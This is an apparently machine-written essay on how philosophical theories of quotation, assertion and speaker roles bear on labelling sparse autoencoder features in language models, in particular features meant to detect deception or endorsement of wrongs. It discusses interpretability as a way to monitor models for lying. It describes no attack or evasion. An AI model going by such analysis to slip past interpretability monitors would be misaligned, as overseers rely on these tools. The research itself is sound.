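# The use–mention distinction applied to interpreting language model features

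## Using words, mentioning words, and features in a language model

In the philosophy of language, the use–mention distinction is the difference between using an expression with its ordinary meaning and talking about the expression itself. Philosophers draw a related distinction between asserting a claim and quoting, reporting or supposing it. Both distinctions matter to interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of language models, because they often look for signs of harm, deceit or crime. Most writing about these things, from court reports to detective novels, does not recommend them.

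Someone who writes "Poisoning the well was right" in earnest, about an actual well in a besieged town, approves of a poisoning. A historian who writes "The commander noted, 'Poisoning the well was right'" repeats the same five words but only reports the commander's approval. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern inside a language model that appears when the model processes either text. The researcher may, in some sense, have detected approval of poisoning, but the pattern could also have to do with poison, wells, or moral verdicts of any kind, and the two texts alone are not enough to tell which.

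### Use and mention

The sentence "Cheese comes from milk, and 'cheese' has six letters" first uses the word "cheese" to talk about a food, then mentions the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Quotation* (2005) draws the same contrast between "Jim went to Paris," which is about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters," which is about his name.

One test for whether a word is used or mentioned is to replace it with another expression for the same thing. Bennett (1988), in *Quotation*, compares "New Zealand has lots of sheep" with "'Sheep' has five letters". Replacing "sheep" with a long description of the animals leaves the first sentence true, but putting that description inside the inner quotation marks makes the second false. Quine gives a similar example with names in *Mathematical Logic*. Cicero and Tully were the same Roman, but it is a fallacy to infer "'Tully'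 has six letters" from "'Cicero' has six letters".

The test also works on the well. If the well was the town's only source of clean water, anyone who asserts that poisoning the well was right can hardly deny that poisoning the town's only source of clean water was right. The historian cannot replace "the well" with the longer phrase inside the quotation marks, because the commander did not write it.

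The modern discussion starts with the German logician Gottlob Frege, and the logicians Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine made the distinction part of a philosopher's basic training. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, needed it to define truth. The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The quotation marks appear on the left because we need a name for a sentence before we can call it true. Tarski added that medieval logicians already had terms for the two roles, *suppositio materialis* for mentioned words and *suppositio formalis* for used ones. Bennett thinks Frege, Tarski and Quine cared less about how quotation works than about preventing people from confusing a thing with its name.

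Quotation marks are a common but unreliable sign of mention. Speakers rarely pronounce them, and some writers use italics instead. Tarski showed how to name "snow is white" without quotation, by listing where each of its letters stands in the alphabet. A program that only looked for quotation marks would therefore miss many mentions. There is also no agreed definition of mention to program in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if mentioning an expression means using it to refer to itself, then one has to use a word in order to mention it. Philosophers agree on simple cases like the one about Jim but disagree about nearly everything else, including how quotation refers and what a speaker adds to a sentence by asserting it.

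### Tokens, vectors and neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and at every layer each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Researchers call these numbers the model's activations.

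The vector for a token also depends on the tokens before it, so we can ask whether a model distinguishes the two sentences in the well example. When the model reaches "right" in the historian's sentence, its layers have already processed "The commander noted", so the vector at "right" can differ from the one in the bare assertion. The vector could therefore encode that somebody else is speaking, but this information is hard to find among thousands of unlabeled numbers.

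A single neuron, one of the units whose outputs make up some of these vectors, rarely stands for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a web server.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more things than it has dimensions. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If the model assigns each thing it represents to a direction, and only a few of those things are present at any one token, the overlaps cause little interference. Still, a strong signal along one direction registers faintly along others, which *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language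 Models* (2026) describes as a tradeoff for encoding so much. On this account, the meaningful unit is a direction, and a neuron, which is just one axis of the space, responds slightly to many directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller neural network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes the model's vector at one token, call it $x$, rewrites it as a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. The first step is the encoder:

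$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each feature, and there are many more features than numbers in $x$. For each feature the encoder multiplies the matching row by $x$, adds that feature's entry in $b$, and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. If the result for some feature is 0.7, that feature has an activation of 0.7 at this token, and researchers say that it "fires". If the result is −0.4, the activation is zero. (The vocabulary is awkward here. The model's activations are the numbers in $x$, and a feature's activation is its entry in $a$.)

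The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's own space. The decoder adds these columns together, each in proportion to how strongly its feature fires, plus a constant. So when researchers speak of a feature they mean one of these directions, together with the rule in the encoder for when it is present. Training adjusts all the matrices and constants to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many tokens:

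$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activation, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the longer list has more than enough room for a plain copy of $x$, so an autoencoder under no pressure to be sparse could copy the numbers across and leave the remaining places empty. The reconstruction would be perfect, but we would learn nothing from the features.

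*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. According to Shu and colleagues, a later variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations at each token.

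Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, focused on 4,096 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Seven months later Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 of the features fired on each token. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how faithfully the method captures what a model computes.

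The autoencoder's training objective compares a vector with its reconstruction and penalizes activation. It does not include who is speaking or whether the speaker means it. The autoencoder will therefore learn a feature for the writer's own approval only if that feature helps reconstruct the model's vectors with little activation. This could happen, since tracking the writer's attitude helps a model predict text, but the method does not guarantee it.

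### Labels, steering and probes

After training, features have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. A person or another language model can do this. The resulting short description is the feature's label.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature, number 31,164,353, that fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly on other bridges and on monuments. After proposing a label, they asked a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well each of roughly a thousand passages on which the feature fired fitted the description. This tests whether the passages that activate the feature refer to the bridge. It can't show whether the feature fires on every reference to the bridge, because Claude graded only passages where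 it fired.

Researchers can check some labels mechanically. Bricken and colleagues had a feature they thought responded to Arabic script, and because Arabic script is a known set of characters, they could test the label by counting. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and 98% of those on which it fired most strongly. No list of characters identifies approval or deceit, so for labels like those someone has to read the passages and decide what they have in common, and that decision can be wrong in ways that counting would have revealed.

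Researchers can also steer the model, adding or removing a feature's direction in its vectors while it runs, and observe how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues prompted their small model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the Arabic feature at the highest value they had seen it take, to check whether the output shifted as the label predicted. They also set the feature to zero on passages in Arabic script and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

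To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property in advance, gathers examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is often a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ with a cut-off. Because the property is chosen first, a probe doesn't need to be labelled afterwards, but it can pick up incidental patterns in the examples. If every approving example began with "I think" and no other example did, the probe may detect "I think" rather than approval.

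### What a label leaves open

The label "deception" on a feature could mean three things. The feature could fire on the word itself, as in a dictionary entry tracing "deception" back to Latin. It could fire on texts about deceiving, such as an honest biography of a swindler, whether or not the word appears. Or it could fire on texts that are themselves deceptive, such as an email from a thief asking the reader to confirm a bank password, even if the email contains no words to do with deceit.

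All these texts could be among a feature's strongest examples, and the one-word label would fit them all. The usual standards for a good label do not remove the ambiguity. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, a feature is interpretable when its values correspond to "the presence or absence of a single concept". Templeton and colleagues likewise ask that the concept be reliably present in the text when the feature fires. But a concept can be present as the topic of a text or as a property of it. The swindler's biography is about deception, while the thief's email is deceptive, and a grader who asks only whether deception is "present" will accept both.

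Templeton and colleagues address a related confusion about the model itself. They warn against reading much into the mere existence of a feature for lying, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model would need to represent deceit just to summarise *Othello*, for example.

The same applies to the example of the poisoned well. A feature that fires on both the assertion and the historian's quotation might correctly be labeled "approval of poisoning", because somebody approves of a poisoning in both texts, but the label doesn't specify who. Anyone who used that feature as an alarm would flag the historian as well as the poisoner, and could not predict this from the label.

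What would a feature have to encode to distinguish endorsing or committing a wrong from merely representing one? Do the features researchers have found in language models encode it?

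## Quotation, reported speech and assertion

The poisoner and the historian write the same five words, but only the poisoner expresses approval. Philosophers have explained this kind of difference in two ways. Some hold that quotation changes what the words mean. Others hold that the words keep their usual meaning and the speaker does something different with them. The first explanation suits sentences like "'Cicero' has six letters", but it works less well for conditionals, irony and reports that use "that", where a speaker can use a sentence with its full ordinary meaning without committing to it.

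### Theories of quotation

The simplest theory, the name theory, treats a quotation as one long word that names a shorter expression. Quine and Tarski both described this view, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy scholars dispute whether either of them held it. On this theory, the parts of a quotation, in Quine's phrase, "count for no more than serifs or syllables". The name "Cicero" is no more relevant to "'Cicero' has six letters" than the verb "let" inside "letters". This explains why we can't replace "Cicero" with "Tully" there, even though both name the same man, any more than we can replace "cat" inside "cattle" with another word for the animal.

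The quoted words therefore lose their ordinary meaning. If the historian's quotation is just a name for a string of letters, we could call the string Ted and write "The commander noted Ted". To learn that the commander approved of anything, a reader would have to find out which string Ted was and what it meant.

Davidson (1979), in *Quotation*, made the standard case against the name theory. If quotations are names without structure, it is no more significant that they all begin and end with quotation marks than that "Atlanta", "Alabama" and "Athena" all begin and end with the letter "a". There are also infinitely many quotations, and we could not understand new ones at once, as we do, if we had to learn each separately. Defenders of the name theory have answers to both points. On the first, Michael Johnson observes that "buzz" is a word with a more than accidental connection to the sound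 it stands for. On the second, Mario Gómez-Torrente observes that a visitor understands "East 6th Street" without having met the name before.

A harder case is the sentence "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'". The quoted words are Quine's, so the sentence mentions them, but they also supply the verb of the clause after "that". If they were only a name, we could replace them with another name, such as "Ted", and the sentence would still be grammatical, but "Quine said that quotation Ted" isn't.

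The logician Peter Geach treated longer quotations as descriptions built up from names of single words, and Tarski and Quine considered a similar method using single letters. A short list of names is then enough to spell out any of the infinitely many possible quotations. But Davidson pointed out that the method works just as well without quotation marks if we give every word or letter an arbitrary new name, so it can't explain what the marks do. It also can't explain how a teacher can put an unfamiliar Khmer character between quotation marks to tell an English class which character the lesson is about.

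Davidson's own proposal, the demonstrative theory, is that quotation marks point to the words inside them. To say that "Cicero" has six letters, we could write the name on its own, then point to it and say "The expression of which this is a token has six letters". (A token is a particular inscription or utterance of an expression.) Semantically, the quoted words are not part of the sentence that quotes them, just as a trout is not part of the sentence when an angler holds it up and says "I caught this fish today".

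On this theory, the ordinary meaning of quoted words plays no role by default, but it can play one, because we can point at anything within range, including words the sentence already uses. On Davidson's reading, a speaker of the sentence about Quine uses its last few words in reporting Quine's opinion of quotation, and also points at them as a sample of the words Quine chose.

Critics replied that pointing is too unrestricted to explain quotation. Someone who says "this" can point at a penguin, but nobody can use "'Bachelor' has eight letters" to talk about a penguin. Bennett added that any inscription belongs to countless kinds, such as a word, a shape or a sample of a typeface, and pointing alone doesn't select one. García-Carpintero, who defends a version of Davidson's theory, compares quotation to the word "we". A speaker who says "we" indicates only the speaker, and the context relates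 that person to a group. Context could likewise relate an inscription to the expression it is an instance of.

François Recanati raised a different problem, which is that a whole story can put words on display without any sentence that introduces them as a quotation. When a storyteller begins, "Once upon a time, there was a beautiful princess named Arabella", the words are not part of a larger sentence, so there is no obvious place for Davidson's hidden "this".

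In a 1998 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with the use or identity theories, Paul Saka argued that mention depends on the speaker's intentions. Uttering a word makes several things available to an audience, including what it stands for, its spelling, its sound and the concept it expresses. A speaker mentions the word by directing attention to something other than what it ordinarily stands for. Quotation marks help the audience notice this, but they aren't required, and Saka counts "Cats is a noun" as a grammatical and true sentence. On this account, the ordinary meaning is still available when a word is mentioned, and a speaker can draw attention to both the word and that meaning. Opponents object that the account allows too much, because "'Money' plays a central role in many people's lives" could not mean that love does, even if the word "money" reminded everyone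 of love.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued that quotation is a kind of demonstration and doesn't belong in the theory of reference. Quotations, they wrote in 1990, "depict rather than describe", in a passage that Shan (2012) reproduces in *Metadiscourse as Unquotation*. Somebody might similarly show how a friend limps by limping across the room. The demonstrator isn't injured, and the audience knows which aspects of the performance are meant to depict the friend. Someone quoting a commander can reproduce the words and leave out the accent, or exaggerate the accent to make the commander ridiculous.

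This theory gives the most natural account of the approval in the historian's sentence. The words keep their ordinary meaning, so we learn from "right" that the commander approved. But the approval belongs to the depicted scene, just as the pain of the limp belongs to the friend.

### Six ways to repeat a thought

Direct quotation is one way to present someone else's thought in writing. Other ways change the grammar, drop the quotation marks or leave out any mention of the other person.

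| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation | The commander wrote, "Poisoning the well was right." |
| Indirect report | The commander wrote that poisoning the well was right. |
| Mixed quotation | The commander wrote that poisoning the well "was right". |
| Free indirect speech | The commander put down the pen. Yes, poisoning the well had been right. |
| Scare quotes | The commander's "right" decision killed half the town. |
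| Irony | (At the graveside) Oh yes, poisoning the well was right. |

An indirect report uses words with their ordinary meaning. A clerk who knows no Latin can quote a Latin letter by copying it out, but must understand the letter to report its content indirectly. "Galileo said that the earth moves" is true although Galileo did not speak English, because the sentence reports the content of what he said, not his wording.

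The reporter still doesn't assert that content, as we can check by adding a denial. "The commander wrote that poisoning the well was right, and it was not" is consistent, while "Poisoning the well was right, and it was not" is a contradiction.

Davidson explained this by splitting the report into two utterances, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indirect quotation* sets out. In the first, "Galileo said that", the speaker uses "that" to point to the second, "The earth moves". The speaker asserts only the first utterance, which is true if Galileo once said something that matches the second in content. The words in the second utterance have their ordinary meanings, but the speaker produces them as a sample.

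The analysis also explains a puzzle about substitution. Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it doesn't follow by logic alone that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves. On Davidson's account, a speaker who reported him that way would be pointing at a different sample, which might not match what Galileo said.

Michel Seymour's *Indirect Discourse and Quotation* (1994) collects what it calls a "very long list of criticisms" of this account. It also argues that Davidson ended up closer than he intended to theories he had rejected, which treat an indirect report as a disguised quotation. Davidson thought that quotation marks point at words and that the word "that" points at an utterance, so his analyses of quotation and indirect speech are very similar. The criticisms concern whether the sentence contains a hidden act of pointing.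 They don't affect the denial test, and any rival analysis has to agree with its result.

Some reports, however, commit the reporter to the claim being reported. If the historian writes "The commander realized that poisoning the well was right", the historian also endorses the poisoning, because nobody can realize something false. "Knew" and "discovered" have the same effect, while "wrote", "claimed" and "believed" do not. Changing only the verb in a report can therefore change whether the reporter endorses the claim.

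Mixed quotation combines an indirect report with a few borrowed words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives two requirements from the example about Quine: the quoted words must help to say what Quine said, and Quine must have uttered them. Neither requirement holds strictly. We can report that Kant said that concepts without intuition "are empty", although Kant wrote in German. A newspaper once reported Alan Greenspan as saying that his accord with Robert Reich had proved "quite a surprise to both of us". If the newspaper had been using those words itself, "us" would refer to its own reporters. Instead, the quoted words have the meaning they would ordinarily have when spoken by Greenspan, so "us" refers to him and Reich.

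In free indirect speech, a narrator gives a character's thoughts without quotation marks or a phrase like "she thought". In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the sentence "It was a wretched business indeed!" is in the narrator's past tense, but the exclamation belongs to Emma, who is alone and regretting her matchmaking. The sentence is grammatically a plain assertion, so a reader has to work out from the surrounding story that it expresses Emma's opinion.

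Readers can mistake reported thoughts for the author's assertions, with serious results. In 1857 the French prosecutor Ernest Pinard accused Gustave Flaubert of glorifying adultery in *Madame Bovary*. One passage he read out follows Emma Bovary's excited thoughts after she begins an affair. The literary historian Hans Robert Jauss later argued that Pinard had taken these thoughts for Flaubert's own judgment because Flaubert had left out the usual signs that they were Emma's. The court acquitted Flaubert.

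Writers use scare quotes to distance themselves from a word. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, teenagers spend more and more time "sexting", and the quotation marks show that the word belongs to a group the writer does not belong to or disapproves of. The writer still uses the word, and still claims that teenagers are sexting. Davidson said he spent a couple of years trying to put mentioned words in single quotation marks and words used at a distance in double ones. He gave up this "absurd and unworkable formula" when he noticed that many expressions belonged in both groups.

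### Irony as echo

An ironic sentence need not contain any word or punctuation that distances the speaker from what it says. Traditional accounts hold that an ironist says one thing and means the opposite, so when Mary says "It's lovely weather" to Peter in a downpour, she means that the weather is awful. Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed instead that irony is a kind of mention, which they called echoic. On their account, Mary is repeating a thought that someone had, or might have had, and showing what she thinks of it, rather than describing the weather.

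Sperber and Wilson later defended the theory in *Irony and relevance* (1998), where they said a speaker can echo three kinds of thing. If A promises to be ready at five at the latest, B can echo the promise ("Sure, you'll be ready at five"), a thought that B attributes to A, or a general standard ("It's a great virtue to be on time!"). Since everybody wants fine weather and punctual friends, such standards are always available to echo. This explains why people blame by seeming to praise much more often than they praise by seeming to blame. The remark "John was certainly knocked out early", about a tennis player who has reached the semi-final, works as irony only if somebody expected or hoped that John would lose. Otherwise there is nothing to echo. On the traditional account, irony simply reverses meaning, so the remark should work either way.

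A mother sees her child's filthy room and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." This remark is harder for Sperber and Wilson to explain, because she does love such children and so isn't distancing herself from the sentence. They answer that she is echoing the idea that this would be a relevant thing to say now, as it would be if the room were tidy. This explains the remark, but it stretches the notion of an echo a long way. Critics had already complained that the source of the echo was vague in many examples.

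The main rival to the echo theory holds that the ironist pretends. On this view, as described in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (Wilson, 2006), the speaker only "makes as if" to perform a speech act and expects the audience to see through it. Mary pretends to be someone foolish enough to admire the weather. Popa-Wyatt (2014) points out that both theories depart from tradition mainly by explaining irony through the attitude a speaker expresses rather than through a second, hidden content. On both theories, "right" in the graveside remark means right, and the speaker condemns the poisoning.

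They also agree that the attitude can come in degrees. Sperber and Wilson cite the speech in *Julius Caesar* in which Mark Antony repeats that Brutus is an honourable man, with more irony each time. The sentence doesn't change, and there may be no particular repetition at which he stops endorsing it.

### Force and content

Gottlob Frege described such cases by distinguishing a sentence's content, which he called a thought, from its force, which is what a speaker does with that content. "Was poisoning the well right?" and "Poisoning the well was right" have the same content, but a speaker uses the first to ask a question and the second to make an assertion.

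In the logical notation of *Begriffsschrift* (1879), Frege gave assertion its own sign, a vertical stroke in front of the content. Modern logicians write it as part of the symbol ⊢, although they now use that symbol for other things too. If $p$ is a content, we can write

$$\vdash p \qquad\qquad ?\,p \qquad\qquad \vdash (p \rightarrow q)$$

for asserting that $p$, asking whether $p$, and asserting that if $p$ then $q$. The third formula has only one assertion sign, and it governs the whole conditional. The speaker asserts a connection between $p$ and $q$ without asserting either of them.

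No form of words guarantees that a speaker is asserting something, although a declarative sentence usually suggests it. Frege denied that a phrase like "it is true that" could provide the guarantee, because an actor on stage can say "It is true that the king is dead" and assert nothing. In *The Thought* (1918), he compared assertion on stage to stage thunder. Davidson later generalized the point, arguing that if a language introduced a special sign of sincere assertion, every actor, joker and liar would start using it at once.

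Geach turned Frege's separation into an argument against a popular theory of moral language. Some philosophers held that to call an act bad is to condemn it, and that "bad" has no other meaning. Geach asked what the word does in sentences where nobody is condemning anything. In *Assertion* (1965) he used an example about tormenting a cat, but the well will do, with "right" and approval in place of "bad" and condemnation:

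1. If poisoning the well was right, then poisoning the river was right.
2. Poisoning the well was right.
3. So poisoning the river was right.

Someone who thinks both poisonings monstrous can sincerely assert the first line without approving of poisoning the well, perhaps to make an ally of the commander see where his reasoning leads. A speaker who asserts the second line does approve. The argument is plainly valid, so the clause about the well must contribute the same meaning to both lines. If approval were part of what "right" means, the word would change meaning between the lines, and the argument would depend on an ambiguity, like "The bank is closed; rivers have banks; so rivers close". The approval must therefore come from the act of asserting the clause.

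Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Defenders of the theory Geach attacked have offered many replies, most of which try to explain what "right" contributes to a conditional when nobody is approving of anything. The point about assertion applies beyond ethics, to "The well is deep" as much as to "Poisoning the well was right".

The conditional also differs from quotation. The historian uses the clause to report the commander's approval, but in the first line of Geach's argument the same clause expresses nobody's approval.

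### Cancelled force

In *Propositional Content* (2015), Peter Hanks rejects the separation of force from content. He starts with predication, the act of applying a property to something. To say that George is clever is to sort him with the clever things, which is a mistake if he isn't clever. Hanks argues that an act can be true or false only if the person performing it takes a stand, so content without force could not be true or false.

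If predicating rightness of the poisoning is already taking a stand, Hanks must explain why someone who says "if poisoning the well was right" doesn't approve of it. He answers that the word "if" creates a cancellation context, in which the speaker predicates in the ordinary way but without the usual consequences, just as an actor who says "I do" in a wedding scene doesn't get married. Words like "or" have the same effect, while "and" does not. The type of act is the same in the first and second lines of Geach's argument, so the argument involves no equivocation.

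Indrek Reiland objected that cancellation faces a dilemma. If the speaker of the if-clause doesn't really predicate anything, then nothing joins rightness to the poisoning, and the clause doesn't express a complete thought that could be true or false. If the speaker does predicate but takes no stand, then neutral predication exists, which Scott Soames had maintained and Hanks had denied.

Recanati tried to avoid the dilemma in *Force Cancellation* (2019) by distinguishing two senses of "force" and two kinds of act. In the first sense, a declarative sentence has assertive force because its function is to take a stand. The second sense concerns whether the speaker takes on a commitment by uttering it. In an if-clause, the speaker simulates the act of assertion, much as an ironist or an actor does. Because the speaker simulates a full assertion, the clause keeps its unity, but the commitment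 is only simulated.

The reply fits irony and free indirect speech well, since in both the speaker seems to be playing a part. It is less convincing for a mathematician who writes "if $n$ is even" and doesn't seem to be pretending anything. A follower of Frege can also say that "what the speaker simulates asserting" is just a new name for the neutral content. The two sides agree on every case involving the commander's well, and both hold that the person who asserts the conditional has approved of nothing. But Frege thinks a bare content needs something added before anyone endorses it, while Hanks thinks endorsement is the default and something has to cancel it. A researcher looking inside a language model might therefore search for a mark of assertion on Frege's view and a mark of cancellation on Hanks's.

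### Who is speaking

All these accounts treat "the speaker" as a single role. In *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1979) argued that this notion is too crude and divided it into three roles. The animator produces the sounds or the marks on the page, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words express.

The EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation, notes that one person usually fills all three roles in everyday talk. But a press secretary reading out a prepared statement is only the animator. A speechwriter is the author, and the president is the principal, who remains responsible for words that others wrote and read aloud. Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, remarked that it is almost always clear who is talking, but that the words are often not the talker's own.

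The roles distinguish forms of report more precisely than quotation marks do. When the historian quotes the commander directly, the historian is the animator and the commander is both author and principal. In an indirect report, the historian chooses the wording and so becomes the author as well, but the commander remains the principal. The sentence "Poisoning the well was right" can therefore have a different author in two texts even though the same person approves of the poisoning in both.

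Speakers can also shift roles over time. Someone who says "I used to think poisoning the well was right" chose the words but no longer holds the opinion. The EMCA Wiki counts this as a change of footing, Goffman's term for the stance a speaker takes toward their words. The speaker's earlier self is the principal of the claim that poisoning the well was right, while the present speaker is the principal only of the claim to have believed it.

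Charles Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies the roles to a recorded conversation in which a woman, Ann, tells a story about her husband, Don. On a visit to friends in their new house, Don had asked whether they chose the wallpaper or had to take it. Ann repeats the question in Don's words, so she is the animator and he is the author, and she holds him accountable for having said it. But she laughs while she speaks his words, so the same stretch of speech reproduces his question and conveys what she thinks of it.

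Goffman's scheme is itself imprecise in places. In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell takes the division of the speaker into three roles to be the core of the idea, but finds that Goffman also used "footing" for an almost bewildering range of other things. Even the notion of a principal combines the position someone publicly takes with the belief that person holds, and the two can differ. A commander who assures the town council that poisoning the well was right, while privately thinking it a crime, has taken the position and is answerable for it, but doesn't hold the belief.

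## What a feature would have to encode to mark endorsement

To endorse a claim is to commit oneself to it, so even the insincere commander has endorsed the poisoning. But texts about the well differ in other ways too, and a feature might respond to any of them. Five variables matter here:

1. Content: what the text says, such as that poisoning the well was right.
2. Source: the person to whom the text attributes that claim.
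3. Force: what the writer does with the claim, such as asserting, reporting or supposing it.
4. Attitude: whether the present speaker, meaning whoever is writing at this point, approves of the poisoning.
5. Performance: whether producing the text is itself a wrong, as telling a lie or making a threat is.

The table gives their values for seven short texts. The force column describes the claim about the poisoning, not the whole sentence.

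| Text | Content | Source | Force | Writer's attitude | Performs a wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the well was right. | The poisoning was right | The writer | Asserted | Approves | Depends on the audience |
| "Poisoning the well was right" has five words. | The number of words | None | None | Not shown | No |
| The commander wrote, "Poisoning the well was right." | The poisoning was right | The commander | Quoted | Not shown | No |
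| The commander wrote that poisoning the well was right. | The poisoning was right | The commander | Reported | Not shown | No |
| If poisoning the well was right, then poisoning the river was right. | The poisoning was right | None | Supposed | Not shown | No |
| The commander rightly wrote that poisoning the well was right. | The poisoning was right | The commander and the writer | Reported and asserted | Approves | Depends on the audience |
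| (In a novel) The soldier emptied the arsenic into the well. | A soldier poisoned the well | The narrator | Narrated as fiction | Not shown | No |

Two entries depend on the audience. A sentence praising a past poisoning is probably just an ugly opinion in a memoir published fifty years later, but it is incitement if an officer reads it to soldiers standing beside a well they could poison next.

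A topic feature would fire on texts about poisoning. A voice feature would fire when anyone in the text expresses approval of poisoning. An endorsement feature would fire only when the present speaker approves of it.

| Text | Topic feature | Voice feature | Endorsement feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim asserted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Words counted | Debatable | No | No |
| Commander quoted | Yes | Yes | No |
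| Commander reported | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claim supposed | Yes | No | No |
| Commander "rightly" reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning shown in a story | Yes | No | No |

The word count is debatable because the sentence is about words, although anyone who reads the word "poisoning" is likely to think of poison.

Simpler features could pass for an endorsement feature on most of these texts. For example, a feature that fires on the claim unless the text attributes it to someone else would correctly fire on the assertion and not on either plain report of the commander's claim. But it would wrongly fire on the conditional, and it would miss the sentence with "rightly", where the writer attributes the claim to the commander and also agrees with it. That sentence differs from an ordinary indirect report by one word, so the pair makes a good test.

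The writer's agreement can also come later, as in "The commander wrote that poisoning the well was right. He was not wrong." A language model's vector at "right" depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it can't encode agreement the writer hasn't yet expressed. At best, an endorsement feature could fire in the second sentence, on words that don't mention poison.

We also have to decide whose endorsement counts. If a novelist writes a book in the voice of an unrepentant poisoner, the narrator approves of the poisonings, but the novelist may not. A feature that fires throughout the book could track the narrator's attitude and still be a poor guide to the novelist's. The same problem arises when a user asks an AI assistant to play a villain.

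### Naming a wrong and committing one

The use–mention distinction doesn't sort the seven texts by endorsement. The indirect report and the conditional both use the claim's words without endorsing the claim. Someone who writes "'Poisoning the well was right' is true" mentions the sentence but also endorses it, since by Tarski's rule the sentence is true if and only if poisoning the well was right.

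The distinction is even less help in finding texts that perform a wrong. A truthful witness who says "The commander lied" uses the word "lied" without lying, while the thief's email asking for a bank password needs no word about deceit. The vocabulary and the act can occur in any combination:

| | Contains "lied" | Contains no word about lying |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "The commander lied," says a truthful witness. | "The well is deep," says somebody who has measured it. |
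| A lie | "I have never lied to you," says the commander, who has. | "The water is safe," says the commander, who poisoned it. |

A feature that fires on the left-hand column detects a word. A feature for lying would have to fire on the bottom row, where the sentences share no vocabulary, and not fire when a miller who doesn't know about the poisoning says "The water is safe". The miller's statement is false but isn't a lie, because the miller believes it. A model would have to infer that belief from the rest of the text.

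A person can perform a few acts by naming them. As the philosopher J. L. Austin observed, saying "I promise" in the right circumstances is making a promise. But nobody lies by saying "I hereby lie to you", and an extortionist is more likely to imply a threat than to name it, for example by saying that it would be a pity if something happened to the well.

### Binding content to endorsement

An endorsement feature has to combine at least two pieces of information, and a small calculation shows how it could do so. Give each token two coordinates. The first is 1 if the token belongs to a claim in favour of a wrong, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the present speaker endorses the claim that the token belongs to, and 0 otherwise. Then define a feature by

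$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{content} + \text{endorsement} - 1.5)$$

| Token from | Coordinates | Sum minus 1.5 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoner's assertion | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The historian's quotation | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| A sincere remark about the well's depth | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| A quoted remark about the well's depth | (0, 0) | −1.5 | 0 |

The feature fires only when both coordinates are 1, so it is an AND gate. Any constant of at least 1 and less than 2 would work in place of 1.5.

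Networks can in principle build such gates without a separate neuron for each one. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. A thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs, which would require as many neurons if each pair had its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a construction in which each neuron instead sums a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1, and fires when at least two of them are active. A later linear step approximately recovers each pair from many shared neurons. If only a few inputs are active at once and the total number of inputs is very large, this takes far fewer neurons than there are pairs. The result shows that a limited number of neurons need not prevent a language model from combining poison with endorsement, but not that training leads it to do so.

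The formula for $f$ also has the form of one row of a sparse autoencoder's encoder. An autoencoder could therefore learn an "endorsed poisoning" feature even if the model represented the two pieces of information in separate directions and never combined them.

The gate needs both coordinates at the same token. Consider two passages made of the same words:

- The commander wrote, "Poisoning the well was right." The well is deep.
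- The commander wrote, "The well is deep." Poisoning the well was right.

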